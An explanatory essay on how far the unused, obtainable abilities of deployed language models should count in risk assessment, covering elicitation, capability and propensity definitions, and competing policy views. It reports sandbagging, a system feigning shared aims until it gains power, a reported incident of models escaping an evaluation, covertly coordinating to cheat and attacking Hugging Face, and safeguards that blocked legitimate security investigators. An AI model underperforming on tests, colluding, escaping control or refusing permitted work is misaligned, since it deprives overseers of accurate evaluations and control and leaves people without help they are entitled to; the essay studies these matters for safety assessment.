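# Whether the unused abilities of deployed AI models matter

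## What it means for a model to have an ability it does not use

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Companies train these models and deploy them in chat assistants, programming tools and customer-service desks. A model's deployment conditions are the users, prompts, tools, permissions, filters and computing budget it has in a particular product. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers test models, partly to learn whether they could help someone cause serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer systems. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, as opposed to what it tends to do.

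A model can behave very differently in a test than in its product. An unused ability, or latent ability, is something a model could do reliably under some conditions but does not do in its present use. People who assess the risks of AI disagree about how much such abilities should count. Some would judge a model by what it does with its current users and tools, while others would include whatever a determined person could get it to do. Both positions depend on what it means to say that a model "could" do something, which is harder to settle than it looks.

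### A customer-service assistant with three scores

Suppose that a delivery company puts a general-purpose language model behind the help page of its website. Customers pick a question from a fixed menu, software turns the choice into a prompt, and the model writes the reply. The model has no tools, so it cannot run code or open a web page. An evaluator wants to know whether this model could help someone attack computers. She takes 100 software-security tasks, each of which requires a working way to exploit a flaw in a practice program. (The company, the model and the numbers are imaginary.)

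Through the website, she completes 0 of the 100 tasks, because no menu item leads to a security task. She then obtains direct access to the model and types in each task as a plain question, and the model solves 5. Finally, a team of engineers works on it for some weeks. They add scaffolding, software that gives the model tools, memory and a working loop, so that it can run its code, read the error message and try again. They raise the inference budget, the computation the model may use on one task, usually counted in tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes). They also lightly fine-tune the model, which means training the finished model further on a small set of examples or tasks. After these changes, it solves 40 of the 100.

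The engineers' work is called elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, more computation or further training to draw out a model's best performance. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's performance in a test or product and the best performance that a stated effort could obtain. This gap is 40 points for the website and 35 for the plain questions. The effort has to be stated because another team with more time or better ideas might have reached 55.

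It is unclear which of the three numbers measures the model's ability. The company could reasonably choose the 0, since its customers can get no more than that. The 5 comes from the model with nothing added. The 40 required equipment that the product lacks, and the fine-tuning changed the model, so a sceptic may ask whether the engineers found the ability or added it.

None of the three is a measure of harm, either. To measure harm, an assessor needs a threat model and an estimate of uplift. A threat model is an explicit account of who or what could cause harm, with which resources and by which steps. Uplift is how much better a person does a task with the model than with what they already had. If a free scanning program already solves the same 40 tasks, the uplift is close to zero.

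### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists have long faced the same problem in people and animals. In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge that underlies a capacity, from performance, the use of that knowledge on a given occasion. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applied the distinction to machines. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake still knows the past tense of "swim". The same speaker fails to follow a sentence with several nested clauses because working memory runs out, even though the grammar is familiar. An English speaker who knows no Mandarin, by contrast, fails to follow a Mandarin sentence because the knowledge is missing.

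Failing because an ability is missing can look the same as failing because something blocks its use. Psychologists tell the two apart by removing the suspected obstacle and testing again, and Firestone gives an example of each outcome. Babies drop their toys as if they had no idea that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. When researchers showed them small puppet shows instead of having them handle objects, the babies stared longer at objects that floated without support, showing that they knew things fall. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but this might only be because of their vocal tract, so researchers taught one of them, Nim Chimpsky, American Sign Language. Nim picked up some words and short phrases but never mastered the syntax. Firestone thinks it is safer to conclude that the competence is absent when the failure persists after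 the obstacle is removed.

The chimpanzee matters as much as the babies for the argument about AI, because the search for a hidden ability sometimes finds nothing. A gap between shown and hidden ability therefore has to be established case by case. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that passing or failing a single test does not prove or disprove a capacity. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) says of cognitive abilities in general that one isolated failure is rarely enough to rule an ability out.

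In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) distinguish performance from competence without using the word "knowledge", which may seem to beg the question when applied to a computer program. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence is its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student who cheats can perform well without competence, and a well-prepared student who panics can perform badly despite having it. Millière and Rathkopf observe that language model researchers guard far more against mistaking good performance for competence than against mistaking poor performance for a lack of it. But a competent model can fail because of task demands unrelated to the ability, limits on computation, or interference between its internal mechanisms.

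The phrase "ideal conditions" needs a limit, though. If the conditions can include any amount of further training, many models could pass many tests, and "competence" would describe the trainers' resources more than the model.

### The conditional analysis

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin give a more exact account. They first define "the model" as the mathematical function at the core of a language model. This function takes a list of tokens and returns a score for every token that might come next. The architecture and the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) determine the function. Harding and Sharadin treat everything else as background conditions, including the wording of the prompt, the procedure that picks the next token from the scores, hidden instructions, filters and tools.

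They regard this boundary as largely a convention. Their guideline is that a feature that stays the same in every evaluation may as well count as part of the model. Someone who assesses only the delivery company's website can therefore treat the menu and the model as one system, which scores 0, but someone who assesses the same model across many products has no reason to include the menu.

The simplest definition of ability is that a model can do X if there are some background conditions in which it reliably does X. Harding and Sharadin take this to be the working assumption of most practitioners. Under this definition, a model that fails under one prompt still has the ability if it reliably succeeds under another. The word "reliably" excludes luck, since a program that picked every token at random would have some chance of producing any answer, and nobody would credit it with abilities for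 that reason.

What the simple definition lets through is coincidence. Suppose a prompt instructs a model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for the sum of 23 and 34. The answer, 57, is correct, and it will be correct as often as anyone repeats the prompt. Yet the model has not added anything. Harding and Sharadin exclude such cases with a condition borrowed from the philosophy of human action, where a long tradition holds that a person can do something if she would do it, were she to try. Their version runs roughly as follows:

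> A model can do X if and only if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds across tasks of kind X when the best explanation of its output is that it is attempting X.

Harding and Sharadin use "try" as shorthand for a fact about explanation, so saying that a model "attempts" X implies nothing about a mind or a will. They propose a behavioural test for trying, in which the output should change when someone changes the input in a way that matters to X and stay the same when the change does not matter to X.

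If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" by adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24 (to 58, if it adds correctly) but stay the same when the question is reworded as "What is the sum of 23 and 34?", because only the first change matters to addition. A model that passes both checks is attempting addition. A model given the earlier prompt, which requires the answer 57 whatever the question, fails the first check because it still answers 57 when 23 becomes 24. Harding and Sharadin add a variant in which the prompt requires a random number between 50 and 60 and the model happens to answer 57. That model is likely to fail the second check, because it will probably give another number when the plus sign is replaced with the word "plus".

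A model can attempt a task and fail. If it gave 56 for the first sum and 57 for the second, no matter how the sums were phrased, it would be attempting addition and getting it wrong, which is the kind of failure that counts against its having the ability.

The same procedure applies to the security tasks. An evaluator could move the flaw in a practice program so that the old exploit no longer works, and separately rename a few variables, which should not affect the method. A model that recites a solution from its training data will miss the moved flaw. Such memorisation is a realistic worry. Harding and Sharadin cite research on causal reasoning that found GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, had largely memorised a standard set of test questions.

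### What the three scores are evidence of

Harding and Sharadin turn the definition into a procedure for evaluators. The evaluators run many tasks under several sets of background conditions, discard the outputs that aren't attempts at the task, and check whether the attempts reliably succeed under at least one set of conditions. This procedure changes the meaning of the scores for the delivery company's model.

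The website's 100 replies about parcels are not attempts at security tasks, so excluding them leaves 0 successes in 0 attempts, which is no evidence about the model's ability in general. The 5 successes in 100 tasks could mean that the model attempted every task and is weak at them under those conditions, or that it refused 90 and solved half of the 10 it attempted. Harding and Sharadin would be wary of the 50% success rate, since a model that attempts only a narrow range of tasks may be attempting the easy ones.

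The 40 of 100 could come from 40 tasks that the model solves every time and 60 that it never solves, in which case it plainly has the ability for some flaws and not for others. Or the model could have a 40 per cent chance on each task. That would be poor in a product that customers depend on. But an attacker who can see at once whether an exploit works can run the model again, and five independent tries give a chance of 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 per cent, of at least one success. Harding and Sharadin accept that how reliably a model must succeed to count as having an ability depends on the ability, and that for some harmful acts a single success anywhere may be cause for concern.

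Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, which on their definition creates a new model, so the 40 strictly belongs to the engineers' version and not to the one behind the website. They still accept it as indirect evidence about the original. Success after fine-tuning that takes very little computation, compared with the original training, suggests that the original model already had the ability, and the amount of computation required might measure how hard the ability is to draw out.

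Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) draw the line differently. They call an ability latent if prompting or steering can elicit it, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Steering means adjusting a model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its parameters. They extracted a pattern of activity associated with step-by-step reasoning from one model and applied it to a smaller model of the same family. This raised the smaller model's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 8.0 to 20.1 per cent without any training. They found greater gains where the receiving model already represented the ability more strongly, which fits better with amplifying an existing ability than with transferring one from the larger model.

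A strict reading of that line would count everything the delivery company's model gained from fine-tuning as "absent". This seems too strict for a risk assessment, because a few examples that show a model how to call a tool or format an answer teach it nothing about security, whereas several thousand worked exploits would. The content of the training examples is probably a better guide than whether any training took place, and an evaluator who reports using 40 examples without describing them leaves out information a sceptic needs.

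Harding and Sharadin list several limits of the behavioural test. It cannot distinguish between two abilities that produce the same behaviour under all conditions. For some tasks, such as translation, almost any change to the input is relevant, so the second check has almost nothing to test. Behaviour also never fully determines its own explanation, so they expect that some cases will require examining the computation inside the model.

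### General and deployment-specific ability

People often care less about what a model can do in some setting than about what it can do in the setting where it will be deployed. Harding and Sharadin use a narrower notion for this, deployment-specific ability. To test it, an evaluator uses the tasks the model will be given in that setting, a match that psychologists call ecological validity. The evaluator keeps the conditions the developer controls fixed and varies only what users can vary, which is usually the prompt. Harding and Sharadin point out that in some customer-service products, customers cannot write their own prompts and must choose from a menu.

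A system can have a narrow ability without having the general one. Harding and Sharadin imagine an appraiser who has memorised which vases in a certain stock are genuine Ming and which are forgeries. He cannot detect forgeries in general, but an auction house that only shows him vases from that stock can still profit from employing him. Similarly, a model that has memorised its tasks can be useful as long as it is not given new ones.

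The opposite case matters more for questions of risk. Suppose a content filter stopped every harmful output of a certain kind, so that the model and filter together could not produce it. Harding and Sharadin say the model would keep the general ability to produce such output but lack the deployment-specific one. The filter masks the general ability. They compare the model to a person who cannot break a vase while it is inside thick, well-secured bubble wrap but who keeps the general ability to break vases. They acknowledge that real filters are imperfect, so the case only serves to clarify the concept.

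The delivery company's menu masks an ability in this way. The website's 0 is a correct measure of the deployment-specific ability, and the 40 is evidence of a general ability behind it. The two figures are compatible because they describe the model under different conditions. Whoever quotes either figure in a risk assessment should therefore say who controls those conditions. The company can replace the menu with a free-text box in an afternoon without changing the model. If the developer had published the model's parameters, known as an open-weights release, anyone could run and retrain the model, nobody could undo the release, and the menu would restrain only the company's own customers.

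### Attempts, propensity and the model that never tries

A model's propensity for an act is how often it attempts that kind of act under given conditions. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. For a single kind of harmful act, multiplying how often the model attempts it by how often its attempts succeed gives the rate of successful acts. If a model attempts an attack in 2 per cent of conversations and 40 per cent of its attempts succeed, there will be 8 successful attacks per 1,000 conversations. The rate will be zero if the model never attempts an attack or if its attempts always fail, and it is impossible to tell which from the rate alone.

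Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, use "propensity" more broadly, for any systematic tendency in behaviour, and show that such tendencies need a different mathematics from abilities. In the standard model of test scores, the probability of success on a task is

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the ability of the test-taker, b the difficulty of the task, a a number for how sharply success depends on the difference, and σ the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. With a tendency such as caution, both too little and too much can spoil the result. One of their examples offers a choice between 10 dollars for certain, an even chance of 30 dollars, and a 1 per cent chance of 500. The middle option has the highest expected value, at 15 dollars; a reckless chooser goes for the 500 and a timid one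 takes the 10. So they multiply two logistic curves, one rising and one falling, which makes success likely only within a band.

In experiments on six families of language models, the two kinds of measurement together predicted behaviour better than either did alone. This supports measuring both, but the experiments tested only mild tendencies (a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and readiness to make assertions about unfamiliar subjects), so they provide no direct evidence about dangerous acts.

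Harding and Sharadin use the same division to interpret the training that makes assistants refuse harmful requests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers adjust a model towards answers that people prefer. This training changes the model's parameters only slightly compared with its earlier training, further fine-tuning easily undoes it, and suitable prompts get around it. They conclude that for most abilities it lowers the model's propensity to attempt a task but leaves its ability, the chance that an attempt succeeds, unchanged.

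Harding and Sharadin's account has difficulty with a case they imagine, in which this training works perfectly and the model never attempts hate speech under any prompt. Most people would say that the training had removed the ability. But the statement "if the model attempted it, it would succeed" might still be true, and then, by their definition, the model has an ability that nothing can bring out. They are unsure whether the statement has a definite truth value in such a case. The evaluator's procedure can't settle the question, because it excludes every output as a non-attempt.

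Both the difficulty and the proposed solution are old ones in the philosophy of action. An agent can do X if some action Y is practically available to her and trying to do Y would typically result in her doing X. For a language model, the proposal defines the practical availability of Y in terms of the total probability of all outputs that would count as doing Y, given the input and the background conditions. If no available action leads to hate speech, the perfectly trained model cannot produce it, and the definition again agrees with common sense.

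The repair also makes the account work better for ordinary, imperfect models. Suppose the delivery company's model always refuses to attack a program but will write a test that checks whether a certain input crashes it. If that test amounts to a working exploit, the model can produce exploits, even though it refuses direct requests for them.

The amended definition still requires somebody to choose a cut-off, because availability comes in degrees and a model that samples its words at random gives almost every output some tiny chance. The definition also holds the parameters fixed, so a model that resists every prompt but starts producing hate speech after an hour of fine-tuning would lack the ability, even though what Harding and Sharadin allow about light fine-tuning implies that such a quick change is evidence that it had the ability all along. They do not resolve this conflict, and for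 a risk assessment the answer may matter less than who can fine-tune the model.

### Five reasons for not acting

A zero on the security tasks can thus have several explanations. They call for different remedies, even though the score is the same.

| Why the model does not act | In the delivery company's case | What would bring the ability out |
|---|---|---|
| The ability is absent | The model never learned how to exploit software | Nothing short of substantial training |
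| Nobody asks | Customers choose from a menu without security questions | A free-text box |
| Something blocks it | The model has no tool for running its code, or a filter stops the reply | Tools, a larger inference budget, removal of the filter |
| The model declines | The model replies that it will not help with attacks | Other wording, or fine-tuning that undoes the refusals |
| The model withholds on purpose | The model gives worse answers than it could, so as to score low | Training on correct answers, in some experiments |

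The last row describes sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. The idea is older than AI safety research, but *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) credits van der Weij and colleagues with formalising it for capability evaluations. Researchers study sandbagging by building models that perform badly unless the prompt contains a password, so the researchers have a known hidden ability to look for.

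As with "attempt" above, "on purpose" can mean only that the wrong answers are best explained by their serving to produce a low score. An evaluator who reads a refusal knows that she has not measured the ability, whereas a sandbagged answer looks like an honest failure. Sandbagged answers could also pass the behavioural test, since a model could make them vary with the input as real mistakes do. The evaluator would then count them as failed attempts and conclude that the ability is absent.

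Deliberate underperformance deserves separate treatment for that reason, but most unused ability has other causes. A menu, missing tools, a small budget and an unfamiliar answer format can produce the delivery company's entire gap between 0 and 40 without any intent on the model's part, so ruling out sandbagging would not close the gap.

Several reasons can also apply at once. If the delivery company gives its customers a free-text box, the model may decline the request. If the request is then reworded, the model may try but fail because it has no tool to run its code. If it is given the tool, it may run out of budget halfway. An evaluator who removes these obstacles one at a time, restoring each before removing the next, can record zero successes every time and report that the ability is absent, even though removing all of them together would have shown 40 successes.

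## The view that a model should be judged by its conduct in use

Safety engineers distinguish between a hazard and a risk. A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as a drum of acid. Exposure is contact between the hazard and somebody it could injure. The risk depends on the exposure and on how likely and how bad the injury would be:

risk = P(exposure) × P(harm, given exposure) × severity.

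People who would judge a model by its conduct in use think that an ability adds little or no risk while it goes unused. Visitors to the delivery company's website never encounter the model's ability to exploit software, so on this view it adds nothing to the website's risk. Similarly, a drum of acid in a locked, empty building is as corrosive as any other, but it poses almost no risk while the building stays locked.

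Engineers have long judged other machines by how they perform in use. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, note that traditional safety engineering assesses a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes the road layout, speed limits and weather. They call this "downstream" safety, and use "upstream" for assessment beyond any particular context. Work on the most advanced AI models is typically upstream, for instance examining whether a model could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. A car built for city streets is not marked down because it would handle badly on a frozen lake. The comparison with AI models is limited, though, because a carmaker can stop the car from driving itself outside the mapped streets, whereas a developer that sells access to a general-purpose model has no list of the places where customers will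 use it.

### Ability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, give the fullest statement of the view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies slowly. They accept that AI's abilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think power, the ability to modify one's environment, is what matters for safety, and that a very able system can have little of it.

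Narayanan and Kapoor divide the feared loss of control over AI into two causal steps. Growing ability gives AI systems more power, and more power leads to a loss of control. People who expect superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) tend to doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they concentrate on aligning powerful systems with human aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent the first step, using methods from ordinary engineering. These include least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires, and circuit breakers, which halt a system when it crosses a set limit. The delivery company's model, with no tools and a fixed menu, is an extreme case of least privilege.

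They also argue that organisations will make a system earn each new permission by behaving well with the previous ones. Suppose someone tells a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. If systems do gain power this way, a record of good conduct is a reasonable basis for trust.

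Starting a system on small jobs can reveal faults that show up early, but a system could also behave well with small permissions and badly with large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss the case in which a system deliberately appears to share its developers' aims until it has enough power. They regard this as an important engineering problem that developers can work on before and after release. A system could also fail this way without deceit, because the small jobs may never present the situation in which it would go wrong.

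Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) later restated the core of their thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*: "Benefits and risks are realized when AI is deployed, not when it is developed." An incident in July 2026 is hard to reconcile with that claim. Kumari reports in *Decoded* (2026) that OpenAI was running an internal cybersecurity evaluation with some safeguards switched off when its models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One of the models was unreleased, yet the harm fell on an outside company. A defender of the thesis could count the evaluation as a deployment with its own tools and permissions. That seems the better reading, but "conduct in use" would then have to cover everything a developer does with a model internally, most of which outsiders never see.

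### Why the setting matters

Narayanan and Kapoor made the argument about settings before the 2025 essay. In *AI safety is not a model property* (March 2024), they wrote that trying to build a model nobody can misuse is "like trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things". Their main example was phishing emails, which trick the reader into opening a harmful link or attachment. Such an email may look like any other message about an urgent deadline. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model is never shown. A model could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all, so email scanners and lists of blocked addresses are better defences.

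They allowed a few exceptions, including sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, objected to blanket statements in either direction and argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. Given these exceptions, the two positions are fairly close.

The phishing example supports the claim that a model's abilities do not determine how dangerous it is. It also makes it harder to judge a model by its own conduct, because a model that has written only polite business emails all year may have written them for a criminal. "Conduct in use" is therefore informative only if it means the conduct of the whole arrangement, including the user and what happens to the output afterwards.

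Narayanan and Kapoor still saw a use for testing obtainable ability. In 2024 they recommended that red teams, groups that attack a system to find its weaknesses, build stronger attack software around models, so that defenders learn early what attackers will soon be able to do. They wanted outside groups to lead this work, and said that developers have little incentive to do it, since a developer that finds its model useful for hacking may have no way to prevent that use. On this version of the view, elicitation is a way to prepare defences, and a high score is not in itself a reason to withhold a model.

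### Tests that resemble the deployment

Ecological validity, the match between test and setting, also matters for assessing risk, because a score may not predict harm if the test differs from the setting in which the harm would occur. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with tests of persuasion from a 2024 study of dangerous capabilities. In some of these tests, people talked with a model and then reported whether they believed a claim, which required no sacrifice. In others, the model tried to get them to give a £20 bonus to charity, which people often do anyway. Neither result is much evidence of whether a model could talk someone into a dangerous act against their own interest. The researchers who ran the tests acknowledged the lack of ecological validity and said they were only measuring ability.

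Another of their examples shows how badly a test can mislead even when its subject is the right one. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It appeared accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors large numbers of false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in validation the tool was partly detecting a condition that doctors had begun to treat. Only a test under working conditions could reliably expose the error.

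The same essay also gives an example that counts against relying on realistic tests. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns. They may well have tested it under the conditions they expected. Testers can only imitate uses they have foreseen, and testing for the best or worst obtainable behaviour has the advantage of not depending on that forecast.

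Realistic tests are also expensive, which limits how often anyone can repeat them. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for about 900 dollars. They favour such "open-world evaluations", long tasks outside a fixed benchmark, but note that these evaluations usually consist of a single run described by the people who ran it. A single run can show that a model is able to do something, but assessing its conduct requires knowing how often it does it.

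### What it costs to count every obtainable ability

Treating each obtainable ability as a danger leads to false alarms. After the July break-in, Hugging Face's security staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but Kumari reports that the models' safeguards repeatedly blocked them. The safeguards could not distinguish people investigating an attack from people planning one. This is only one incident, but Narayanan and Kapoor predicted this kind of error in 2024. The problem was how developers responded to the ability. A developer could measure the same ability and still avoid blocking verified security teams by giving them wider access.

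Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, argue that restrictions on what a company may release burden the company and the public, while the attacker has other options. In their main historical example, the United States government restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It later lifted the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan do not rule out precaution, but they want a stronger justification for restricting something before anyone has shown the harm.

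Kapoor and Narayanan's strongest example is fuzzers, programs that find flaws in other software by feeding it large numbers of unusual inputs. For years, fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders had the same tools and better access to their own systems, and fuzzers became a standard part of defence. An assessor who looked only at ability would have called them dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the internet's earlier security crises were painful, and that for a while fifteen-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines.

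Their remaining complaint is that limiting access to models draws attention away from other defences, such as protecting hospital networks or screening orders for synthetic DNA. This is plausible for governments, which have limited time for AI policy. It is less convincing for model testing, because developers pay for much of it themselves and probably would not spend the money on hospitals instead.

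### Marginal risk and the steps to a harm

Assessors who distinguish ability from risk still need a way to estimate risk from ability. In early 2024, during a dispute over open-weights models, a large collaboration that included Narayanan and Kapoor proposed assessing marginal risk. This is the additional risk from releasing a model, compared with the risk that existing models and other technologies already create, after allowing for existing defences. In March, Narayanan and Kapoor reported that the collaboration had found a low marginal risk from open models for automated detection of software flaws and a substantial one for sexual images of people who had not consented. The finding on software flaws applied to the models and tools of that time, so it would be a mistake to cite it for the models of 2026.

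The result also depends on the baseline. Suppose ten models appear in succession, and each raises an attacker's chance of success by 2 percentage points over the one before. No model looks important compared with its predecessor, but with the tenth, the attacker's chance of success is 20 points higher than before the series began. An assessor can detect this cumulative increase by comparing each model with a fixed baseline as well as with its predecessor.

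In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, Musheno finds the same approach in updated guidelines on misuse from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. He develops it with a metaphor of ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. Its height represents how hard that point is for the actor to reach, not how bad the harm would be. The ladder is what the actor can use to get there, including money, skill, materials and access. Most actors already have part of the ladder, and AI may add some of the missing rungs.

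Suppose someone wants to steal a hospital's patient records and a model can supply a working exploit. A novice with the exploit still has to find the right machine, move through the network and get the data out unnoticed. A criminal gang may have people for all of that and lack only the exploit. The model has the same score in both cases, but its help makes the gang able to carry out the theft and leaves the novice far from able to. Musheno therefore calls an ability dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm".

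His survey shows that the steps a model cannot complete by itself vary widely by field. A model can explain uranium enrichment but cannot supply centrifuges. In biology, researchers used specialised models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, then synthesised and tested nearly 300 and obtained 16 working viruses. This required expertise and extensive laboratory work. In cybersecurity, almost every step is digital, and the models that attacked Hugging Face carried out much of the process on their own.

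The ladder shows why a high test score can mean little. But an assessor still needs the score to fill in the ladder, because nobody can say which rungs a model would add without finding out what it can do. An assessor who knew only how the delivery company's website behaved would have to leave that part blank.

### The premise that carries the argument

The case for judging a model by its conduct can now be set out as four premises:

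1. Harm requires an act under real conditions, by a person or system with access to the ability and the other means that the act needs.
2. Tests and records that resemble those conditions predict such acts better than the best performance engineers can obtain.
3. The conditions will stay as they are, or someone will notice a change and respond before serious harm follows.
4. Restricting models because of abilities that nobody uses costs more than it prevents.

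If all four premises hold, an unused ability should not by itself raise the assessed risk. Hardly anyone disputes that harm requires an act. The premise about prediction is reasonable as long as conditions stay fixed, and the premise about cost assumes that the abilities will mostly remain unused. Both therefore depend on the premise about change, which makes it the most important of the four.

Its first half, that conditions will stay as they are, is weak, since the delivery company could swap its menu for a free-text box at any time. Narayanan and Kapoor do not rely on it either. They think AI's social effects are harder to predict than its technical progress, and point out that the spread of AI companions and the harms of flattering chatbots surprised most observers. So the argument depends on noticing changes in time, which means

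time to notice + time to respond < time from the change to serious harm.

How well this view holds depends on who controls the model. The delivery company has to build the free-text box itself, so it will know about the change and can test it first. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can search its records for misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that this is much easier than having the model judge each request, because an analyst can look at hundreds of requests from one account and may have a completed attack as evidence. They also said that developers had published too little to show how well it worked. With open weights, the developer has no such records and may learn of a change in use only after an attack.

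### Whether past inaction is evidence

Critics of the view object that a clean record is weak evidence about conditions other than those that produced it. Like the website's score of 0, a million harmless replies about parcels are consistent both with a model that cannot exploit software and with one that can but is prevented only by the menu. If a free-text box is added, the first model's record will stay clean but the second's may not, and a longer record of menu use would not help to tell which model is deployed.

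In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) discusses whether AI is a normal technology. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's summary, he objects that AI can develop abilities its developers don't know about, so earlier technologies are a poor guide to its risks. He thinks this could justify preventing companies from selling some products.

In their reply, Kapoor and Narayanan want society to rely on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, and they don't defend the clean record. Their proposals include rewards for people who report software flaws, AI-assisted security testing for schools and power grids, and tighter screening of synthetic DNA orders. These measures work whether or not an attacker uses AI. They also work against abilities that every tester missed, which is an advantage over any policy that starts from a list of known abilities.

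But the reply depends on institutions acting quickly, and much of the evidence on whether they do comes from Kapoor and Narayanan themselves. They point out that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and put the gap between the most advanced models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. They call the US government's record on resilience underwhelming. Musheno adds that an update to the federal framework for screening DNA orders, due in August 2025, was still unfinished a year later. Screening is one of the main defences outside the model, and its defenders are already asking people to rely on it.

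Noticing a change also doesn't guarantee an adequate response. According to a timeline of the Hugging Face incident that Musheno cites, OpenAI discovered weeks beforehand that models in training were using shared infrastructure to coordinate and cheat. The company patched the immediate flaws and resumed training. Within days the agents had rebuilt their communication channel, which they later used in the attack.

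*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter in September 2026, attributes the Hugging Face incident partly to poor security and holds that known methods of control would have prevented it. It expresses cautious optimism that control can keep pace with growing ability if companies and governments invest enough in research, usable tools and changes to how AI companies are run. This position is more conditional than the general claim that risks arise in deployment, and it is uncertain whether companies and governments will invest enough.

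In a note the same month, Narayanan named one case where the condition could fail. He wrote that growing ability need not be bad for safety as long as people keep enough points of oversight and invest in understanding and controlling the systems. He made an exception for fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems without human involvement. Abilities could then change from one system to the next before anyone had a record of how the earlier one behaved.

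## The view that obtainable ability must be counted, and the rules built on it

Every new model raises a milder form of that problem. When a developer decides whether to release one, no customer has used it yet, so there is no record of its behavior in use. The records of earlier models help only partly, because the new model may be able to do things they could not. Some assessors therefore want to count obtainable ability, meaning whatever someone could get the model to do with realistic effort, even if nobody has done it yet.

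### Why a record of use may come too late

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its policy on abilities that could lead to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI treats past deployments as an important source of information about existing risks, but it expects some risks to be new and accepts that it may need strong safeguards against harms that have never happened. When harms are this severe, it is unacceptable to wait for a few cases in order to estimate how often they occur.

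One of OpenAI's conditions for tracking an ability closely is that the harm would be immediate or beyond repair. Immediate harm leaves almost no time to notice a change in use and respond to it. The argument for counting obtainable ability therefore applies less to gradual harms, such as those from chatbots that flatter their users, because people have a chance to notice and correct them. OpenAI handles the risks of persuasion outside this framework because they do not meet its criteria.

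Conditions also change after release, often without the developer's involvement. When a company sells access to a model, some customers will connect it to tools the company never tested. Methods of elicitation also improve. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cite a security test on which new scaffolding raised an unchanged model's score more than tenfold. A model can therefore become more useful to an attacker without any change to its parameters.

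A developer that runs the model on its own computers can respond to such a discovery by removing a tool, closing accounts or withdrawing the model. Once the weights have been released or stolen, it can do none of this, and anyone with a copy can use every later improvement in elicitation. A developer deciding whether to publish the weights therefore has to forecast what people will be able to do with the model for as long as anyone wants to use it.

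### Arguments from inability

Another reason to count obtainable ability is that people can argue about it without knowing what a model is inclined to do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) separated the question of whether a model has dangerous capabilities from whether it tends to use them for harm. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) set out several ways for a developer to argue that a system is safe. The simplest was inability, the claim that the system could not cause a catastrophe. The others relied on control measures, on the system's trustworthiness or, for much more powerful systems, on the advice of credible AI advisers.

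Inability is appealing because a low success rate limits harm by itself. If testers could show that the success rate is at most 0.1 per cent, there would be at most 1 successful attack per 1,000 conversations, even if the model attempted one in every conversation. The testers would not need to know how often the model tries, or why.

An argument from good inclinations is much harder to establish, since it has to hold for every user, prompt and tool. Barnett and Thiergart discuss "honeypots", tests that give a system an apparent chance to do harm unobserved. Taking the chance is evidence of a bad inclination, but declining it is only weak evidence of a good one, because the system may have recognised the test. The argument from inability also has a weakness, since it assumes that the test brought out the model's real ability, which would be false if the model were sandbagging.

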